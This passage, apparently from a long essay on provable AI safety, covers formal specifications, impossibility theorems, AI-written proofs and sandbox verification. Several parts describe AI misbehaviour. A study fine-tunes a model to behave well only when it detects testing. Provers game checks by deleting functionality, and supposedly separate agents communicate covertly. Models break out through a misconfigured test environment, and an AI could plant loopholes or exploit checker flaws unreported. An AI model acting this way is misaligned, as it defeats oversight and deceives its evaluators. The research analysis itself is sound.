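Ammann proposes an over-approximation for viruses, which is to refuse an order if any protein in the virus might help it enter a human cell. If a virus had 10 proteins and human cells had 3,000 kinds of surface protein, the program would check 30,000 pairs, which is far less work than simulating a body. Ammann acknowledges that the rule would also block some useful gene therapies. It would not cover toxins or crop diseases. It would be sound only if somebody could limit the error in every predicted interaction, so Dickson's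 objection about incomplete rules applies here too.

A sequence's function still does not determine whether it will cause harm. A laboratory may need a dangerous sequence to develop a vaccine, so the risk also depends on who orders it and why, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* notes. A program can check a customer's signed permit but cannot prove how the customer will use the sequence.

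"Never help cause a pandemic" is harder again. One might try to write it as:

P(pandemic if the machine fills the order) − P(pandemic if it refuses) ≤ ε

Someone would have to choose ε and estimate both probabilities from a model of the virus, the customer and the public health response. If ε were one in a billion per order, a million orders could raise the risk of a pandemic by up to 0.1 percentage points.

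The formula has a worse problem. Suppose ten companies could each fill the same order. If one refuses, the customer can go to another, so the difference in the formula is close to zero for each company. All ten could fill the order and satisfy the specification, even though the attack would have been impossible if all ten had refused. A proof would not reveal this mistake, because the mistake is in the definition of "help".

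| Rule for the synthesiser | What somebody has to supply | Prospects for a proof |
|---|---|---|
| The program refuses every order that matches the list | The list and the code | Feasible now |
| The machine makes only what the program allows | A model of the hardware and of possible tampering | Feasible in part; depends on inspection |
| It makes nothing with a listed harmful function | A model of function with known error limits | Perhaps for some toxins; no general method |
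| It supplies only people who will do no harm | A model of each customer's future behaviour | Only for substitutes, such as a valid permit |
| It never helps cause a pandemic | All of the above, a model of society and a definition of "help" | None in sight |

Regulators have also chosen a rule near the top of the table. On 5 November 2026 the US government published a policy requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers, who check customers and screen orders of 50 letters or more (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The biologist Kevin Esvelt welcomed the policy but warned that someone could still split an order among several suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend screening beyond federally funded science. Both criticisms concern harm that could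 occur even if every approved supplier follows the rule.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some researchers argue that verification would fail even with a perfect specification. They usually start from Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what programs do. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

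No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it ever deletes a certain file. Suppose a program M does not touch the file, and a new program runs M and then deletes the file. The new program deletes the file exactly when M finishes, so an algorithm that could check every program for deletion could also tell whether any such M finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

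The standard reply is that a verifier can approve the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest, so it does not have to decide whether every program is safe. A checker that approves only programs without a delete instruction never approves one that deletes the file, but it also rejects some safe programs, such as one whose delete instruction never runs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that Rice's theorem rules out checking arbitrary AI models, and proposes building systems from operations already proved safe. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) goes further and argues that the theorem does not in general settle whether traits such as being moral or contained are decidable.

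*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines what such a gatekeeper can achieve. The gatekeeper can read a program's code and take unlimited time, but must support each approval with finite evidence that a machine can check. The programs can run forever and use unlimited memory. For the rule "never perform the forbidden action", the gatekeeper can confirm every violation by waiting for it to happen, but no set of checkable rules can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one.

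One of Pérez-Acle's example programs checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote. Another program searches for a proof that the rulebook approves it and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound rulebook can never approve this program, so the program never performs the action and is one of the safe programs the rulebook misses.

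A time limit makes the question decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But no checker can be right about every program and always finish much sooner, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. In a test on 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Running the longest ones for eight steps missed 30 per cent of the unsafe programs, while 128 steps caught them all.

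Pérez-Acle also proves what remains possible. If O is the set of programs the gatekeeper must admit and P the set of all permitted programs, it needs a checkable set A with

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

Existing tools such as the eBPF verifier already work this way. The verifier checks extensions to an operating system's core and admits only those it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. To be practical, A must include enough useful programs, and the theorem does not establish that it does. Pérez-Acle also states that the forbidden operation is a specified event, not a model of harm. The theorem therefore assumes the step that Dickson considers impossible.

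*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can decide for every such system whether a proven safety property will survive the next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can stay certified as safe, and that such a system is no longer general. The conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, unless "general" means free to make any change. A system could keep changing and stay certified if it accepted only changes that came with a new proof of safety. It would miss some safe improvements, and nobody knows how much less capable that would make it.

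### A limit on tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that evaluators who see only what a system does cannot tell which of two possible systems they have if the two behave identically in the tests but differently elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability. The proof also assumes that the evaluators observe a finite set of situations and that the system can respond to clues that it is being tested.

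The last assumption already implies most of the conclusion, so the practical question is how often training produces such systems. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to follow the rules when a prompt made clear it was a test and to behave differently otherwise. This shows such a model can exist, but not that ordinary training tends to produce one.

Testers can reduce the problem by making tests resemble real use. If I is the information the system gets from its surroundings about whether it is being tested, the probability of any behaviour can differ between tests and use by at most √(2I). When I is 0.005, the limit is 10 percentage points. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require an I of at most 5 × 10⁻¹³, which no tester could realistically confirm. Santos-Grueiro suggests that verifying alignment would require information from inside the system.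 A verifier that reads the weights has such information, but it would still need a definition of alignment in terms of those weights.

### Specifications written by AI

Omohundro expects AI to turn textbooks and engineering manuals into formal models. Dickson replied in 2024 that AI had shown much more promise at proving theorems than at modelling biology or collecting the data for such models. Theorem provers have improved since then, but this does not resolve the objection, because the models still need measurements that proofs cannot provide.

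AI could still help people critique specifications. Ammann describes an assistant that suggests changes to a specification and looks for surprising cases that satisfy it. For the pandemic rule above, it might find the case of the ten companies that all comply. This could help because a person who would struggle to write a complete definition of harm can often see at once that a particular case is wrong.

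Somebody then has to check the result, because any formal specification used as the standard would itself need checking. Ammann therefore wants people to be able to read and audit every model, and would not let AI automate the whole process. Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 clauses and gets ten wrong. Reviewers who catch nine errors in ten would leave one. That might be acceptable if the errors were accidental, but an AI trying to create a loophole would need only one, and would put it where reviewers were least likely to look. Several teams could write specifications independently and examine every case on which they disagree, although this would miss any harm that all of them forgot.

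Ammann also suggests limiting the freedom an incomplete specification leaves the AI. If 1,024 programs satisfy the specification, the AI can convey 10 bits through which one it picks, or pick the one whose side effects it prefers. If it also has to prove that no other answer satisfies the specification, it can only give that answer or decline. This works for some mathematical problems, but most engineering tasks have many acceptable answers.

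### What would settle the dispute

Both sides accept that proofs about lists are possible, so another one would change few minds. A better test would take a complex field in which people can count the harms, such as hospital drug dosing. The dosing proof described earlier covered only overdose in a model of the body. A fuller attempt would define serious harm from dosing in general, model how patients vary, and prove that such harm follows at most one treatment in 10,000.

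The team would publish the specification before the system treated anyone. Doctors who had not seen it would then record every serious harm from dosing in, say, 100,000 treatments at hospitals that had not supplied data for the model. The proof allows about 10 harms of the specified kinds. If the doctors found 30, the world model would almost certainly be wrong. If they found 8, but also 200 serious harms of kinds the specification had left out, the proof would be correct but would cover few of the serious harms.

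Supporters would have a strong case if the limit held, the specification covered nearly all the harms the doctors found, and the system treated patients as well as its uncertified rivals did. They would need to repeat this result in other fields, including some where people were trying to cause harm. If each new version of the specification missed a large share of the harms, Dickson would probably be right about medicine, even if similar proofs worked for electricity grids.

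## What changes when AI writes the proofs

Programmers can state many useful properties of software exactly, for example that a program never reads memory outside the space it has reserved. They seldom proved such properties, because a proof took years of expert work. The usual benchmark is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that controls what all the others may do. It had about 8,700 lines of C and a proof of about 200,000 lines. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that seL4 took roughly two person-years to build and 20 to verify. At that rate, one person verifies about 435 lines of code a year, and a million-line program would need about 2,300 person-years.

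Several positions in the dispute depend on how much work proofs take. Tegmark and Omohundro assumed that AI would make proofs easy to find, and ARIA cancelled its machine-learning project partly because general-purpose models were improving so fast. Engineers who wanted a verified guard had to keep it small because proving more took too much work. If proofs become easy to produce, guards can be larger and do more, but a critic who doubts that anyone can write the specification still has no reason to change their mind.

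### From 20 person-years to 102 days

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) of MIT describe how they verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that students use in their coursework. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to help write 1.6 million lines of proof about 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The project took 102 days from the first idea. Even if both of them worked on it full time, that is about 0.56 of a person-year, or a thirty-sixth of the labour that seL4 took, for a kernel three quarters of the size.

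The comparison is rough, since the two theorems cover different things and the figure leaves out the cost of computing. The researchers were also experts who designed the framework and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. But another project points to a similar saving. For *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), Philipp supervised an agent that wrote 77,700 lines of security software, including encryption and a messaging client. A tool proved 49,280 conditions about the code. Supervision cost between a twentieth and a fortieth of what verification by hand would have.

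The change was quick. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an earlier version of Claude Code that could complete many difficult proof steps but needed an expert to manage the whole project. The xv6 researchers still did much of that managing, so their result is stronger evidence that AI reduces the work of writing proofs than that the process can run without experts.

### Why the author of a proof need not be trustworthy

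As in Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, a small program checks what the AI writes. For xv6 this program was part of Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean. Suppose a step in a proof concludes that a program's next read falls inside a ten-item list. The proof needs one earlier line showing that the read's position is between 0 and 9, and another showing that any such position is inside the list. The checker confirms that both lines are present and that the conclusion follows from them. If the AI made up either line, the checker finds no justification for it and rejects the proof.

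Long proofs are therefore less of a problem than they seem. The xv6 proof has about 240 lines per line of code, ten times seL4's ratio, but people have to read only the theorem.

### Turning tests into theorems

The largest project so far avoided writing specifications by hand. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project, a collaboration with Theorem, a formal methods company. The two companies started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it random data. Each library's developers write short programs, called fuzz harnesses, that pass this data to the library's functions. If a harness crashes, the library probably has a bug.

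Anthropic and Theorem compiled each library and harness into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. They added checks that crash the program on invalid memory accesses that might otherwise go unnoticed. Their software combined this program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux to generate a theorem: for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed check. Claude wrote a proof in Rocq, whose checker accepted or rejected it.

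The number of possible inputs below 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so random testing could never cover a noticeable share of them. Working from compiled code also means people don't have to trust the compiler. Some harnesses test for more than crashes. If a harness compresses data, decompresses it and checks that the result matches the original, a proof that the check never fails covers that property too.

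When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the new version. This made it easy to cheat by removing functionality, since a program that does nothing never crashes. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged and audited every change.

Lim and colleagues report applying the method to 239 test entry points in 123 libraries and finding hundreds of bugs. Some of the bugs appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or about 750,000 per entry point. The method still uses a great many tokens and does not yet reuse proofs when libraries share code.

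*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions that the company Harmonic, whose system Aristotle solved olympiad problems in Lean, now also verifies C programs and hardware designs. Hardware matters here because Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs to cover chips as well as the programs that run on them.

### A correct proof of too little

Lim and colleagues object that developers never meant a fuzz harness to be a specification. They illustrate the problem with an invented library that lets a user open a stream of data, read from it as often as necessary and close it. Suppose the stream holds 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. The first request returns bytes 1 to 40, so only 24 remain. But the library limits each request to the total length of the stream instead of the length that remains. The second request therefore copies 40 bytes, including 16 from past the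 end of the stream, which could contain part of a password.

The harness for this library opens a stream, reads once and closes it. A first read starts at the beginning, where the total and remaining lengths are equal, so the theorem is true and Rocq would accept a proof of it. A programmer who saw the word "verified" and read from a stream twice would still trigger the bug.

Somebody has to define which sequences of calls are legal, because a harness that called the functions in random order would soon try to read from a stream it had never opened, and the program would crash through the harness's own fault. Lim and colleagues had AI agents work out these rules from each library's code and documentation, checked the results by hand, and published harnesses for 29 libraries that allow every legal sequence. They offer these as challenges for AI provers. The proofs will be harder because they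 have to cover sequences of any length and all the state the library keeps between calls.

The rules can be wrong too. If they forbid something that real programs do, the proof will miss any bug this causes. If they allow something illegal, the theorem will be false even though the library is fine. Still, a list of legal calls is much less to review than the library.

Philipp's project had the same kind of gap. Several critical defects went undetected even though the tool had proved all 49,280 conditions. A set of true conditions can easily leave out the important one. For example, a program that accepts every password can be free of memory errors. In another case, two companies announced in October 2025 that they would verify all the core chips of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Gunton (2026) explains in *On Formal Verification and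 a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work established strong security properties, but only for certain parts of the product.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but Lim and colleagues, at a university, reached the same conclusion. AI can also write the formal models, though not always in a useful form. The forum post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that a model can be correct but so awkward that it is very hard to prove anything about it.

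### Thirteen million lines about one equation

The clearest test of how large a single proof can become comes from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In 2024, mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began translating a proof into Lean, a project they expected to take years. In 2026, dozens of Claude agents completed a translation in 11 days.

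Anthropic says the proof is 13 million lines long and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents wrote about six billion tokens, or roughly 460 for each line of the finished proof. Their first attempts failed because the agents lost track of each other's work. They succeeded after moving to a shared platform that recorded how the theorems depended on one another, so each agent could see what still needed proving. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, gave only occasional instructions about what to do next.

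| Project | Subject of the proof | Lines of proof | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem, 2005 | Every flat map needs at most four colours | 60,000 | People |
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | People |
| xv6, 2026 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.6 million | AI agents, with close direction from two experts |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, 2026 | One statement about whole numbers | 13 million | AI agents, with occasional direction from one researcher |
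| OSS-Fuzz libraries, 2026 | 239 test programs | 180 million | AI agents |

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the figure for the four-colour theorem and calls that proof a landmark. The Fermat proof is more than 200 times as long. Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant for the same task, told The Next Web that the result reveals nothing about mathematics, since everybody already accepted the theorem (*The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*). AI systems also prove new results. AlphaProof Nexus has solved long-standing open problems, with a computer checking every proof, according to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*.

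The Fermat proof matters to the dispute about AI because it is one connected argument, in which thousands of theorems written by different agents had to fit together. The size of a proof is now a much weaker objection than it was. But the example is unusually favourable. The statement fits on one line, a program confirmed that it matched the version already in Lean's standard library of mathematics, and nobody had to model a machine, a hospital or a person.

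### What an agent can reach and what it wants

AI companies surround their models with ordinary software, including operating systems, sandboxes that confine a program, and the interpreters that carry out an agent's tool calls. Proofs that AI makes easier to write apply directly to this software. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND and the security company Irregular, more than 20 specialists from industry, government and elsewhere ranked ways to make AI more secure. Permission rules for AI agents came third in importance. Formal verification of security properties came ninth, and would aim to prevent specific dangerous actions, such as an AI system sending data out without permission. Gekker and colleagues disclose that one of them co-founded a company that could profit from both recommendations, and RAND had independent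 reviewers look for bias.

A theorem about what an agent can reach might take this form:

for every program π in the sandbox and every address d, if π can send data to d, then d is on the approved list

The rule covers every program π, including one that tries to escape, so the proof requires no knowledge of the agent's aims. The xv6 theorem already includes a modest version of this guarantee. A user may run any unverified program in a sandbox, and the program cannot damage the kernel or change any file that was not already open to it. After a restart, the system behaves as specified.

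Even so, the confined program can print anything on the screen, and if it were a capable AI, it might persuade the person reading the screen to help it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also did not prove that one program cannot leak information to another. That property would be important for AI agents, because in an OpenAI test, supposedly separate agents found a way to communicate. Researchers would need a separate proof that covers every channel in their model of the machine.

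Configuration matters as much as code. The Claude models broke into real companies because somebody had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake, and a flawless proof about the sandbox's code would not have prevented that. The xv6 proof covers both the kernel and the exact contents of the disk when the machine first starts. A proof about a test environment could likewise cover its network settings. If those settings allowed a route to the internet, the proof would fail, and the engineers would know about the problem before they started the test.

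None of this establishes anything about what the agent is trying to do. For example, a proof that an agent can email only colleagues on an approved list holds whether its messages are useful or fraudulent. Faster proof-writing also doesn't provide the missing definition of honesty in terms of a network's activations.

There is another reason to doubt that success with software will carry over to neural networks. When a programmer writes a loop that stays inside a list, there is usually a reason it does, which an AI can often find by reading the code and spell out in a proof. Nobody put such reasons into a trained network. Even in the small transformers of the compact proofs, part of the error had no known pattern. AI agents could search for patterns much faster than people can, but if a network has no short explanation of why it behaves well, there may be no short proof to find.

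### Errors in the machine model and the checker

Even official models of a machine can contain mistakes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the model published by RISC-V International, the body that maintains the processor standard. While writing proofs about the xv6 kernel, they found 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the model. A proof that relies on a faulty model may not hold for any real processor. In this case, trying to write a proof exposed the fault, which is a point in favour of the method, but it might not always do so.

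Most people also run open-source libraries on x86 or ARM processors rather than RISC-V, and with a more complicated standard library called glibc. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge this limit, and two security companies, Zellic and V12, have started to close the gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with the function that compares two pieces of text. It has 14 instructions in the simpler library on RISC-V, while the glibc version that runs on the researchers' processor has 316, with 45 jumps between them.

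About six weeks after starting, the team published a proof about a complete run of one such program. The theorem assumes the exact processor the team used for development, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference. It also allows the program to crash during start-up. Many of these assumptions could be removed with more work, which AI makes easier, but somebody has to notice each assumption first.

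Readers of a machine-checked proof must still trust the checker. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a proof of the theorem a few lines long that Lean appeared to accept. The proof exploited a function that cuts a piece out of a text. When the function was called for one character at an impossibly distant position, its mathematical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that the same piece of text was both empty and not empty, a contradiction from which any statement follows.

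The trick relied on an optional feature that trusts the results of compiled code, not on a fault in Lean's core checker. Lean lists any use of this feature among a proof's assumptions, where a careful reader would have seen it. Anthropic's proof of the same theorem uses only Lean's three standard assumptions. Lean's developers fixed the problem within five days. But Trail of Bits found it while testing a code-review method with an AI model, GPT-5.6. An AI under pressure to prove something false could look for such flaws too, and would not report them. Running each proof through several independently written checkers would make this harder, because a flaw would have to exist in all of them.

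Software around a proof can fail even when the checker is right. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* tested a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, with random data. The theorem did not cover the Lean runtime, the supporting code that runs alongside Lean programs, and the test exposed a memory error there.

### What would show that cheap proofs reach beyond software

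Cheap proofs help most where proof was the main expense. Let m be the cost of building a system, modelling its surroundings and writing the specification, and p the cost of proof by hand. If AI makes proof k times cheaper, the total cost is

m + p/k

For seL4, m was about 2 person-years and p about 20, if all the verification counts as proof work. With k at 30, the total falls from 22 person-years to about 2.7. For a hypothetical hospital device that needs 15 person-years of measurement and modelling and 5 of proof, the same k reduces the total only from 20 to about 15.2. Even if the proofs took no time, the total would still be 15.

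Projects outside software could therefore provide evidence by publishing how they spent their time. Suppose the teams in ARIA's programme certified an electricity or supply-chain system, and the whole job, including measurements, took a small fraction of the usual labour. If the certified limits also held in operation, at sites whose data the modellers had not used, this would show that easier proofs had made physical systems easier to certify. If the proof took a week and the model took three years, the critics would have been right that the main difficulty is modelling.

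Trained networks need a different test, since their developers know every weight, so no measurement is missing. Researchers could give AI agents a series of ordinary language models, each ten times the size of the last, and ask for a proof that each model closes quotation marks correctly in at least 90 per cent of the texts in a very large, precisely defined set. OpenAI's researchers have traced how a weight-sparse model does this, so the task is not hopeless, but the connections in ordinary models are much more tangled. If the proofs grew about tenfold with each model, spending more on AI provers could carry the method to larger systems. If they grew a thousandfold, or the agents could prove only limits too weak to be useful, then the cost of writing proofs was not the main obstacle for neural networks.
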